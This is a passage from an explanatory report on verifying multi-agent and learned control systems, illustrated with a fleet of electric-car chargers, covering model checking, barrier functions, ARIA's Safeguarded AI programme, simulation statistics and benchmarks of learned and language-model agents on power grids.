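Model checking automatically tests whether every possible run of a finite model satisfies a temporal-logic property. For example, suppose two car chargers on a street share a cable that can supply only one car at a time, and each charger follows the rule "start if the cable is free". This system is small enough to check by hand.

1. **Build the model.** Each charger is either waiting or charging, so the pair has four joint states. The model also lists every possible step from one state to another.
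2. **State the property.** The chargers must never both be charging: □¬(charging₁ ∧ charging₂).
3. **Search exhaustively.** The program begins with both chargers waiting, follows every possible step, and continues from each new state until it finds no more.
4. **Report the result.** If some run breaks the property, the program prints that run as a counterexample. If none does, the property holds in the model.

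If both chargers check the cable at the same instant, the search fails immediately because both find the cable free and start. The engineer can see from this one-step counterexample what to fix.

Suppose the engineer makes the chargers take turns to check. The model must now record whose turn it is, which doubles the number of states to eight. The search reaches six of them, and the two chargers are not charging at the same time in any of the six, so the safety property holds.

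The recovery property □(waiting₂ → ◇charging₂) still fails. The counterexample is a loop in which charger 1 never finishes and charger 2 waits for ever. Real car batteries fill up, so the engineer can reasonably assume that every charging session ends. The property holds under that assumption, but the proof would not apply if a charger got stuck in its charging state.

### Checking a robot swarm

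*Towards Temporal Verification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and Fisher, 2011) applied model checking to the alpha algorithm. A longer study by Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), placed two or three robots on a small grid whose opposite edges joined up, and checked whether every robot would keep regaining contact.

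When the robots all moved at the same time, every two-robot case passed and every three-robot case failed. In one counterexample, two robots head north together while the third heads south. The third robot loses contact after one step, turns round and follows the others at the same speed, so it never catches up. The leading pair do not turn back because they are still in contact with each other. Dixon and colleagues reproduced the failures in a separate simulation. The failures matched a flaw that was known from earlier work on the algorithm and had been fixed in an improved version.

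The result depended heavily on how the model treated time. When the robots moved one at a time, even two-robot swarms failed. One version of the model allowed a robot to take hundreds of steps before the other took any, which real robots do not do. Dixon and colleagues had expected that version to be the most realistic. They concluded instead that simultaneous movement was the better model, because the real robots travel at nearly the same speed and check their contacts several times per step.

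No model checker could have settled that question, because it was about the robots rather than the model. The safer choice also varies, as the two chargers show, since they failed when they acted simultaneously and passed when they took turns.

### State explosion

Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, because the number of joint states grows exponentially. This growth is called state explosion. If each agent has 10 possible states, six agents have 10⁶ joint states and 20 agents have 10²⁰. A computer that checked a billion states per second would take a thousandth of a second to check every joint state of six agents, but about 3,200 years for 20 agents.

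In the swarm study, the number of states became a problem with three robots. On a grid of 25 squares, with four directions and two modes of movement, one robot has 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 states, two have 40,000 joint states and three have 8 million. When the robots moved simultaneously, the search took less than a second for two robots, but up to an hour for three on the smallest grid and longer on the next larger one.

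Better software lets model checkers handle more agents, but the number of joint states still eventually outgrows it. Some model checkers represent large sets of states as compact formulas and process each set in one operation. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, used this approach to check a system of five robots with 2.76 × 10³⁴ joint states in 197 seconds, but their program did not finish within the time limit for seven robots.

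### Counting agents instead of tracking them

If the agents are identical, engineers can often record only how many are in each state, rather than the state of each agent. They can discard even more detail by recording only which states contain at least one agent. The table shows the effect for agents with 10 states each.

| Agents | All joint states | Possible counts of agents in each state | Possible sets of occupied states |
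|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10⁶ | 5,005 | 847 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | about 10 million | 1,023 |
| 100,000 | 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | about 3 × 10³⁹ | 1,023 |

Counting how many agents are in each state makes 20 agents easy to check, but a large fleet still has far too many cases unless each agent's model is very simple. If each charger has only three states (waiting, charging and full), 100,000 chargers have about 5 billion possible combinations of counts, which a computer could check.

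The method assumes that agents in the same state are interchangeable, but chargers on different streets are not. 40 cars charging on one street may overload its cable, while 40 spread across a city would not. Engineers would have to keep a separate count for each street, which would increase the number of cases again.

A model that records only which states are occupied can cover a fleet of any size, but it represents one charging car and a thousand in the same way. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore tracked the state of each of the few robots named in the property and recorded only the occupied states for the others. They proved that if a property holds in this simplified model, it holds for any larger number of robots. If the property fails in the model, it may still hold for the real swarm, because the model includes some runs that no real swarm could produce.

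### Cutoffs and their limits

Sometimes checking a small group of agents is enough to establish whether a property holds for every larger group. The smallest group size for which engineers can prove this is called a cutoff. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) developed a cutoff method for one class of multi-agent systems in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, and their 2015 paper extended the idea to the alpha swarm.

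The swarm's failure with three robots did not show whether adding robots would fix the problem. Kouvaros and Lomuscio studied a version in which each robot needed two neighbours on a grid of 25 squares. Their program took about nine minutes to show that the cutoff was three, and 15 seconds to find that a three-robot swarm can lose contact for good. Because the cutoff is three, every larger swarm can also lose contact for good. This means that at least one possible run fails, not that failure is likely.

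The proof covers every swarm size, which no simulation could do, but it assumes identical robots on a finite grid. The model also leaves out collision avoidance, so many robots can occupy the same square, which real robots could not do.

A cutoff also depends on how the agents interact. In one arrangement, an agent may act only if all the others are in permitted states, such as a charger that starts only if no neighbour is starting. For these systems, *Parameterized Model-Checking for Timed-Systems with Conjunctive Guards (Extended Version)* (2014) cites an earlier cutoff roughly equal to the number of states in one agent's design, and finds that adding timers does not increase it. This is encouraging for chargers, which rely on timers, but the paper also cites a proof that no general method can check the safety of networks in which each agent has several clocks.

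The mathematics can also contain mistakes. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) found that a cutoff published earlier for agents arranged in a ring was valid only for simpler properties than claimed. An engineer who relied on the claim could have checked too small a group and wrongly approved all the larger ones.

Cutoffs do not always exist, and the general problem is undecidable. No program can take any agent design and any property and correctly determine whether the property holds for every number of agents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio cite a 1986 proof of this by Apt and Kozen. The problem is undecidable because a group of agents can act as a computer, with each agent storing a small part of the computer's memory. A program that could predict the behaviour of every such group, whatever its size, could also predict whether any given computer program will ever finish,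 which Alan Turing proved impossible.

Undecidability means that engineers cannot count on an automatic tool to give an answer for every design, so they have good reason to choose designs that are easy to verify. They may still be able to prove that a particular charger fleet is safe.

### Contracts between components

Another way to avoid joint states is to give each component an assume-guarantee contract, which states what the component will do if its surroundings meet certain conditions. Engineers check each component against its contract, then check that the contracts are compatible.

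Suppose seven chargers on a street share a 50-kilowatt cable. Each charger's contract guarantees that it draws at most 7 kilowatts, assuming that the voltage stays in its normal range. The cable's contract guarantees that the voltage stays in that range, assuming that the load is at most 50 kilowatts. Seven chargers draw at most 49 kilowatts, so the contracts are compatible. If each charger has 10 states, engineers check 70 states in seven separate searches instead of 10 million joint states. They can also see in advance that an eighth charger would require a new arrangement, because it would raise the maximum load to 56 kilowatts.

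If each charger's behaviour depends only on the voltage a moment earlier, and the street starts in a safe state, then each safe moment leads to another. The reasoning is therefore not circular, even though the chargers and the voltage depend on each other.

The method assumes that the contracts cover every interaction that matters. A contract that only capped the power drawn by Virginia's data centres would not have prevented the 2024 disconnection, because the danger came from a sudden fall in demand. Contracts would suit a fleet with many owners, but only if each owner could rely on the others' proofs.

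A general proof can also replace exhaustive search. In *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (2023), Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah modelled when one agent may rely on another to carry out a task. They stated two rules that had to remain true, one of which was that no agent relies on itself in this sense. Their software automatically proved that the modelled event preserved both rules. Such a proof does not require a fixed number of agents. However, the example is small, and the agents' "trust" is a relation in the model, not a human user's trust.

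### Adding probabilities

Probabilistic model checking suits rules that rely on chance, such as the random delay. Engineers attach a probability to each step in the model, and the model checker calculates the chance that a property holds. Unlike an estimate from repeated simulation, the calculation covers every run of the model.

Suppose ten chargers on a street each independently pick a random start time within a ten-minute window, and the cable can tolerate at most three starts in the first minute. Each charger has a 10% chance of starting in that minute, so the chance that four or more do is about 1.3%. If a faulty update gives all ten chargers the same random delay, the chance rises to 10%. Both calculations are exact, but the engineers have to find out which one describes the real street.

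Researchers have used these methods on swarms. Dixon and colleagues describe an earlier study of foraging robots that ignored the robots' positions and counted how many were resting, searching and so on, to check properties such as the swarm's energy. Ignoring positions is reasonable when energy is the concern, but it would be a mistake when checking a street cable, where location matters. In *Probabilistic Verification of an Ant-Based Swarming Algorithm*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt analysed flying vehicles searching for a target and presented their results as a complement to simulation.

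### Barrier functions for continuous systems

Load, voltage and temperature vary continuously, so a model cannot list all their values. Engineers can instead look for a barrier function, which assigns a number B to every state. B must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. It must also obey an inequality such as

dB/dt ≥ −γB

where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes and γ is a positive constant. The closer the system gets to the boundary at B = 0, the more slowly B may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that if a valid barrier function exists for a controller, the system is guaranteed to be safe. Nobody has to calculate its path.

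For a cable with a limit of 50 kilowatts and a load of L, a natural choice is B = 50 − L. With γ set to 0.1 per second, the inequality becomes

dL/dt ≤ 0.1 × (50 − L)

When the load is 30 kilowatts, the chargers may increase it by up to 2 kilowatts per second. At 45 kilowatts they may increase it by only 0.5 kilowatts per second, and at the 50-kilowatt limit they may not increase it at all. A load that starts below the limit can approach it but never cross it. If something else pushes the load to 60 kilowatts, the rule requires the chargers to reduce it by at least 1 kilowatt per second, which helps the cable recover.

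The guarantee depends on continuous control. If the chargers updated their rate of increase only every 20 seconds, they could start at 30 kilowatts, add 2 kilowatts per second for the whole interval and reach 70. Engineers would then need a version of the inequality that limits the total change between updates.

### From one cable to a network

Several chargers can share the same barrier function. With ten on the street, each may use a tenth of the permitted increase:

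dLᵢ/dt ≤ 0.01 × (50 − L)

where Lᵢ is the load of charger i. Adding the ten inequalities gives the limit for the whole street. Each charger needs an up-to-date reading of the total load, but no central controller has to command it. An eleventh charger that followed the same rule would make the load approach the limit faster without crossing it. An electric shower that suddenly drew 8 kilowatts could push the load over, because it does not follow the rule.

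Mobile robots can use a more local version. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a group as safe if and only if the neighbourhood around each agent is safe, then looks for a barrier function that each agent can apply to its own neighbourhood. This works well for collisions, which involve robots close to each other. It would miss the 10 p.m. surge, when every street could be within its limits while the combined demand of 250,000 chargers lowered the frequency of the whole grid.

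Electricity networks have both kinds of limit. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) trains agents to control power-electronic devices and notes that designers can build a device's own limits into how each agent chooses actions. Voltages, however, depend on how the network responds to all the agents together.

### Learned certificates and neural controllers

When a system is too complicated for anyone to write a barrier function by hand, engineers can train a neural network to act as one. This learned certificate does not have to come from a trustworthy source, because a separate program can check it. Training tests the inequality only at sample points, and a certificate that passes at all of them could still fail in between, so the checker has to cover whole regions.

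A neural controller might set how fast the load on the 50-kilowatt cable rises. For every load between 40 and 41 kilowatts, the highest rate the inequality permits is at least 0.9 kilowatts per second. The checker calculates an upper bound on the rate the neural network could command anywhere in that range. If the bound is 0.9 or less, the whole range is safe. Otherwise the checker divides the range into smaller pieces and repeats the test on each.

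*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) used similar bounds to verify larger neural barrier functions than the best earlier exact solvers could handle. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) applies learned certificates to connected systems that must reach a goal while avoiding danger.

Large networks remain difficult because of a continuous form of state explosion, in which the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each variable into ten ranges gives 10⁶ regions for six variables and 10²⁰ for 20. Methods that divide only where necessary need far fewer regions, but they still have to deal with many variables at once. Local certificates avoid some of this growth if the danger is also local.

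### ARIA's change of direction

Safeguarded AI, the largest public programme described here, originally included infrastructure among its targets. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, backs it with £59 million. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also sought to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's output against a safety specification before anyone acts on it.

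The programme dropped much of this plan. It cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity.

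A new thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann attributed the change to the pace of AI progress and the falling likelihood of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The £18 million went to tools that help AI agents produce and check proofs. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to verify production software and hardware.

The new direction could still help infrastructure. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use. Such a firewall would make it harder for an intruder to send false commands to chargers, but verifying it would not show that chargers obeying genuine commands keep the grid stable. Ammann also hopes to return to energy and transport as the tools mature.

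### SAGEflex and GradMAP

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project from the original programme on MARL for electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, which is almost exactly the imagined fleet. The Oxford group saw MARL as a way to coordinate millions of devices, but wrote that its lack of safety guarantees prevented grid operators and aggregators from adopting it. The project set out to create test problems and a training platform, then extend the platform to work with ARIA's gatekeeper.

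Its main published method for coordinating such devices is GradMAP. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) simulated 1,000 homes, each with a battery, heat pump or generator, on a standard test network. Every home had its own small neural network, which used eight local readings, including the time, price and voltage, and did not communicate with other homes during operation.

A central training program adjusted all 1,000 neural networks, using a simulator to calculate how each home's actions affected voltages across the power network. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation processor. The trained agents then ran on 31 consecutive days that were not in the training data. Operating costs were about 12% lower than in a simple baseline in which, among other things, the batteries stayed idle.

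The voltage results are measurements and do not guarantee that voltages will stay within limits. On one of the test days, Zhou and colleagues compared agents trained with information about voltage limits to agents trained without it. The upper limit was 5% above the nominal voltage.

| | Trained without voltage limits | Trained with voltage limits |
|---|---|---|
| Highest voltage above nominal, phase 1 | 8.10% | 5.81% |
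| Highest voltage above nominal, phase 2 | 4.89% | 5.50% |
| Highest voltage above nominal, phase 3 | 8.62% | 5.95% |
| Total cost for the day | $4,452 | $4,724 |

The largest violation fell from 3.62 to 0.95 percentage points, while costs rose by about 6%. However, all three phases exceeded the limit, including one that had been within it before. All 31 test days were in January, so the results do not cover other seasons.

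GradMAP enforces some limits in every modelled case, but only on single devices. For example, its battery model stops charging when the battery is full, whatever the neural network outputs. The voltage limit, which depends on all 1,000 homes, was only a training target.

Related methods, including some described as "safe", have a similar weakness because they constrain averages, which can hide dangerous peaks. *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (2026) limits the expected cost of violations. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) keeps the average electricity use of a group of buildings below a threshold. A cable that carries 40 kilowatts for 23 hours and 100 kilowatts for one hour has an average load of 42.5 kilowatts, which is below a limit of 50, but it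 may still overheat.

### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification has been rare mainly because proofs took experts so long to write. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make verification far cheaper and bring it into ordinary software development. People do not need to trust the language model that writes a proof, because a small, separately verified program checks the proof and rejects every invalid step.

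Some evidence already supports this argument. Ammann cites research on AI systems that reason in formal mathematics at olympiad level, and ARIA's eight projects are testing whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware. A failed proof attempt can still be useful, because it may expose a bug that engineers can fix. A successful proof covers only the stated property under the stated conditions. For example, a proof that a program never crashes with a memory error may apply only to inputs up to a certain size.

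Proofs that take little effort to produce would be especially useful for software that changes often. Each monthly update to the chargers risked invalidating their safety case. If an AI system could prove after each update that the program still draws its delay from the charger's own random-number generator, and never copies it from a shared message, engineers could rule out one cause of synchronised starts before releasing the software. AI may also find barrier functions and contracts that people would miss. The general problem would remain undecidable, but engineers only need a proof for their own fleet.

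The main objection is that a valid proof can rest on a poor model or establish the wrong property. Ammann accepts this and writes that as verification grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People will have to examine those most carefully. For example, proving that a charger's software is memory-safe does not rule out the charger starting at the same second as 250,000 others. An AI system might also prove that demand rises slowly among chargers that use the delay, when the grid operator needs to know about all chargers. The checker would not detect the mistake, because the proof itself would be valid.

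The result for two robots in the alpha swarm depended on how time was treated, which shows how much an assumption can matter. The swarm's designers noticed this because they had watched real robots. If AI produces thousands of proofs a day, people may not have time to examine the assumptions behind each one. Ammann's programme is therefore funding ways to show reviewers hidden assumptions and unusual cases. ARIA also requires teams in its cybersecurity projects to state their assumptions clearly, and a separate team attacks each system after it is verified.

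Proof is still useful despite this objection. Poor specifications and unrealistic assumptions cause trouble with or without proofs, and a proof at least forces engineers to write them down. Making proofs easier to produce helps engineers rule out many software errors and leaves them more time for other risks. For the chargers, the remaining questions include how many owners cancel the delay, whether the aggregator's register is complete, and how other devices respond to the same price. Engineers can answer these only by collecting evidence from the real fleet.

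## What simulation and trials can show

Engineers can collect some of that evidence before the fleet goes live. They usually start with cheap tests of a simplified system and finish with expensive tests of the real one. For the charger fleet, the sequence might look like this.

| Stage | What engineers do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model | Calculate how many chargers can be waiting, charging or full at once | Anything the model leaves out, such as which street a charger is on |
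| Simple simulation | Run thousands of nights with idealised chargers | Sensor errors, delays, electrical details |
| Detailed simulation | Run the chargers' real software on a simulated power network | Faults that nobody thought to simulate |
| Hardware test | Connect 30 real chargers to a test network | Effects that need thousands of chargers |
| Field trial | Install chargers on real streets | Rare events, such as a grid fault on the coldest night of the year |

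The earlier stages are still needed because they can reveal problems that the later ones miss. One multiplication is enough to predict the 10 p.m. surge, but a hardware test with 30 chargers would never reveal it. The hardware test might well reveal that a frequency sensor drifts as it warms up, which a simulation would show only if somebody had already thought to include it.

### Four levels of testing for a robot cloakroom

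*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* compared four of these levels on a single system. Researchers at the University of Bristol used a small version of the cloakroom from AERoS. Five robots wandered at random in an arena 3.7 metres square. When a robot found one of the three carriers, the platforms that hold people's belongings, it lifted the carrier and took it to a strip along one wall.

The researchers set two requirements. To keep the fire exit clear, no robot could enter a red zone beside it, and only one at a time could enter the amber zone around the red one. To prevent crowding, fewer than 10% of the robots could stand still for over 10 seconds outside the delivery strip. With five robots, none could stand still that long there, because one robot is 20% of the group.

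They examined the swarm in four ways:

- **A formal model** counted how many robots were searching, picking up, dropping off, or avoiding an obstacle during one of those tasks. A probabilistic model checker called PRISM tested about 55 properties, such as the chance that a robot would enter the red zone by a given time.
- **A simple simulation** ran 1,000 times for 200 seconds each. Its robots recognised every object correctly, and carriers vanished once delivered.
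- **A detailed simulation** ran 10 times for 200 seconds. It included friction, collisions and sensor noise, and used the same code as the real robots.
- **Real robots** ran five times, with separate cameras tracking their positions. This test covered only the fire exit.

The swarm broke the fire exit rule at all four levels, but to different extents. In the formal model built from the simple simulation, a robot was in the red zone for 14 of 200 one-second steps. The figures were higher in the detailed simulation and with the real robots.

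| Average time per 200-second run | Detailed simulation | Real robots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s | 1.6 |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s | 4.0 |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s | 2.6 |

The simple simulation also broke the crowding rule. Its robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than working, so they could in principle keep avoiding each other for ever. Nobody checked this on the real robots.

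The agreement about the fire exit is convincing because a single robot in the red zone was enough to break the rule. A rule with a threshold would have been harder to judge. If it had allowed 60 seconds in the red zone, the swarm would have passed in the detailed simulation and failed in reality.

The evidence from the four levels also wasn't fully independent, because the researchers took the formal model's probabilities from the simulations, averaged over all the runs. Any mistakes in the simulations therefore carried over into the model, and the averaging removed the differences between runs.

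*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* attributes the gap between the detailed simulation and reality to the robots' random movement and to small inaccuracies that build up during a run. The real figures were higher on all three measures, which hints at a systematic error, but five runs are too few to tell. The cameras also lost sight of robots at times, in one case for 22.8 seconds.

Working at several levels improved the design. Verification engineers noticed that the first version of the simple simulation had no separate drop-off state, and the designers added one. The researchers also suggested marking the fire exit with a Bluetooth beacon that the robots would avoid, then repeating the tests.

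### How many clean trials are enough

The cloakroom swarm failed quickly. When a system passes every test, engineers have to decide how many passes are enough.

Suppose every trial has the same chance p of failure and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

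(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once per million hours, engineers need about three million hours without a failure, which would take one system 342 years. If one failure occurs in that time, they need about 4.7 million hours in total. The charger fleet's requirement allowed one failure in 10,000 price falls, so demonstrating it by trial alone would take about 30,000 price falls without a failure, or 82 years at one a day.

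### Why 1,000 agents are not 1,000 trials

A fleet of 250,000 chargers accumulates three million charger-hours in only 12 hours. That record gives engineers some evidence about faults that strike chargers separately, such as a worn-out switch, but very little about failures of the whole fleet, because all the chargers shared one grid, one price signal and one version of the software. Engineers have observed the fleet as a whole for 12 hours, so by the rule of three they can rule out only fleet-wide failures that happen more often than once every four hours.

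Most situations lie somewhere between complete independence and complete dependence. If the outcomes of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then n agents provide about as much information about the average failure rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.01, which nobody would notice by comparing two chargers, the answer is 91. With a correlation of 0.1 it is 10, and if all the agents always succeed or fail together, it is 1.

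More agents therefore cannot replace more trials. Engineers need different nights, seasons and regions, and for fleet-wide failures each night counts at most once.

### Statistical model checking

Simulation makes it easy to run many separate trials. In statistical model checking, engineers run a simulator many times with fresh random conditions, check automatically whether each run satisfies a property, and use the results to estimate the probability that the property holds. *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* (Herd, Luck and colleagues, 2015) used this approach to estimate how likely emergent behaviours were in a robot swarm.

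The number of simulation runs needed to estimate a probability does not depend on how many states the system has, whereas exhaustive model checking has to account for every joint state. About 9,600 runs are enough to estimate any probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, whether the fleet has ten chargers or 100,000, although each run takes longer for the larger fleet.

But one percentage point is far too coarse for safety. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), the failure probability of a highly reliable system can range from one in 1,000 to 10⁻²⁰ or lower. To estimate a probability of one in a million to within 10% of its true value, engineers would need about 384 million runs, or 12 years of computing at one second per run.

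### Making rare failures happen more often

Two methods can reduce this cost. With importance sampling, engineers make the cause of a failure more common in the simulation and then correct for the change. Suppose a faulty software update affects one night in 10,000. The engineers make it affect half of the simulated nights, 5,000 times too many, so they count each failure on those nights as 1/5,000 of a failure. If 150 of 1,000 simulated nights end in such a failure, the estimated probability is

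150 / 5,000 / 1,000 = 0.00003

or three in 100,000.

Importance splitting divides the path to a failure into steps without changing the probabilities. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) describes these steps as levels, each less rare than the final event. For an overheating cable, the levels could be rising temperatures. Engineers start 1,000 runs at the normal temperature, keep those that reach the first level, start 1,000 new runs from where those left off, and repeat this at each level. If a tenth of the runs reach the next level each time, six levels give a probability of one in a million from only 6,000 short runs.

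*Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016) applied splitting to railway interlockings, which prevent signals and points from sending trains into each other's path. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the method's efficiency depends strongly on the choice of levels. Splitting also helps little when a failure happens in a single step. A cable heats up gradually, but a faulty update can synchronise every charger at once, leaving no intermediate level to start from. Importance sampling can handle the update, but only if engineers already know to include it.

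Both methods estimate how often the simulated fleet fails. If the simulator gives every charger its own random delay and cannot represent a shared fault, more runs will make the estimate more precise but will not correct the error caused by leaving out shared faults.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, measured what such differences do to learned traffic lights. They trained controllers in one simulator and ran them in another that stood in for the real world, changing one thing at a time. They divided the possible differences into four kinds:

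- **Observation:** sensors fail, give noisy readings or cover only a short stretch of road.
- **Action:** a light changes later than the controller requested, or traffic rules forbid the change.
- **Transition:** vehicles move differently, for example in snow or with heavy loads.
- **Reward:** the city wants something that the training did not measure, such as lower emissions.

All four problems made the traffic-light controllers perform worse, across ten road networks based on five real places. Delayed actions reduced performance the most. The controllers made a decision every 10 seconds, but the lights responded 20 to 60 seconds later. This was also one of the easiest problems to reduce, by predicting what the traffic would be like when the lights changed. Failed sensors caused a smaller initial loss, but even the best remedy often made performance worse.

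For the charger fleet, engineers should measure the real delay between a command and a charger's response and put it into the simulator. Varying the training conditions more broadly may not help. Al Rafi and colleagues found that the most effective remedies usually estimated the particular thing that had changed.

The researchers used a second simulator to stand in for reality, so they could isolate each difference exactly but could not discover differences that neither simulator contained. They also left out pedestrians and did not combine differences.

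A simulator can also score well for realism and still get a crucial detail wrong. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) examined SMART, a learned simulator with the top realism score in a competition. In one scene, cars turning left failed to give way to oncoming traffic, and several collided. An engineer testing traffic lights in that simulator could blame the lights for crashes that the simulated drivers caused.

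### Learned agents on simulated power grids

Several recent tests put learned agents in charge of simulated grids. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) worked with grid operators on the most demanding of these, *MARL2GRID-TR*. Each agent controlled some of the substations and could connect or disconnect lines and rearrange equipment. The main measure was survival, the fraction of a run for which the grid kept working. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) had used the same measure for single agents.

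In simulated runs of up to 28 days on a grid of 14 substations, the best group of agents kept the grid going for about 22 days on average, or 79% of the maximum. The figure was 38% for a single controller with access to the whole grid and 18% for doing nothing.

The researchers also trained agents to respect explicit safety limits. Survival fell to 19% when the limits covered unmet demand and the grid splitting into islands, and to 4% when they covered overloaded lines. On a grid of 118 substations, the best method failed to control the connections. Adjusting the output of generators and batteries was easier, but the group's 58% survival was below the single controller's 67%, so decentralisation did not help in this task as it had in the other.

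The simulator advances in five-minute steps and omits fast electrical changes and the details of protective equipment. It therefore could not have revealed the German inverters' shared threshold or the voltage-dip counters in Virginia's data centres. Short runs can also miss collapses that would happen later. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) tested its controller in runs of at most 200 steps, whereas the 28-day runs had 8,064.

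Wang, Nimalsiri and colleagues (2026) simulated between 200 and 3,218 car chargers on models of an Australian network in *HetGPS*. Without a safety filter to correct the agents' choices, 3.93% to 7.74% of voltage readings were outside the permitted range, depending on the network. With the filter, the figure was 0.52% to 3.44%, and at least 99.06% of cars were ready when their owners left. Counting only ready cars would have missed the remaining voltage problems.

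That test covered 100 days, all from the same year. For the reasons above, 3,218 chargers over 100 days do not amount to 321,800 independent trials. The simulation also made one decision per hour, so it could not show a voltage problem that lasted ten minutes.

*Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test in which each of four charging stations had its own agent, with voltage readings only from its own part of the network. Over 100 simulated days, the average voltage violation was about 45% smaller than with competing methods. Violations still occurred, and some may have been much larger than the average, which was taken over the whole network and every time step.

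### Language-model agents as grid engineers

Most tests of language models give them an engineer's desk work instead of direct control. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the most dangerous pairs of line failures on a test grid. Each agent could check 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs before reporting the 20 it judged worst.

GPT-5.5 correctly reported 30% of the true worst 20, on average. A simple rule that checked lines in order from most to least heavily loaded found 52%. Three smaller models reported 8% or less. One of them, Command-R, found 13% but usually failed to submit its report. None of the language models tried to fix the problems, although they had a tool for doing so. A conventional program reduced the overloads by about 8%.

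Mylonas and colleagues also define a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous cases missing from an agent's checked report. This is the right kind of measure for infrastructure, because an engineer may assume that whatever the report omits is safe. But in this test, 52 pairs counted as dangerous and a report could list only 20, so even a perfect agent would have missed 62% of them.

*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) mainly measured whether agents completed a job. In one task, an agent had to repair a faulty computer model of a solar plant by changing four settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten attempts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in nine. At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten attempts are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and nine successes with a rate of up to 39%. Every attempt used the same solar plant, so the results show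 how consistent the agents were but not how they would cope with a different plant.

In the second task, agents had to identify the most dangerous short circuits and test ways of keeping the grid stable. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all ten attempts, and a small Qwen model completed none. Most failures came from trouble operating the simulation software, not misjudging the danger.

Other projects count broken limits directly. The grid-repair agent in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) earns credit for a repair only if no voltage or line-loading violations remain when it reruns the simulation. *Grid-Agent* (2025) uses several language-model agents to clear violations on standard test networks, and tests each solution in a protected simulation first. The paper concludes that these precautions make the system suitable for critical infrastructure. That claim is too strong,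 because a check inside a simulator cannot catch a problem the simulator leaves out.

Traffic tests can be very short. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) used one simulated junction and five one-hour runs. Even five flawless hours would be compatible with an average of one failure every 100 minutes.

The table separates the safety limits that the main tests measured from their measures of task success.

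| Test | Safety limits | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues | Overloads, unmet demand, islands | Time the grid kept working |
| Wang and colleagues | Share of voltages out of range | Cars ready on departure |
| Huang and colleagues | Average voltage violation | Energy cost, unmet charging |
| Mylonas and colleagues | Overloads after line failures, by a simplified measure | Worst cases found |
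| Zhang and colleagues | Voltage and stability, as part of the task | Jobs completed |
| Al Rafi and colleagues | Near-collisions, in one group of tests only | Travel time |

These measures differ too much for anyone to use them to compare one system with another. Al-Refai and colleagues found the same lack of standard tests for trustworthiness in all four engineering fields they surveyed.

### Evidence after an update

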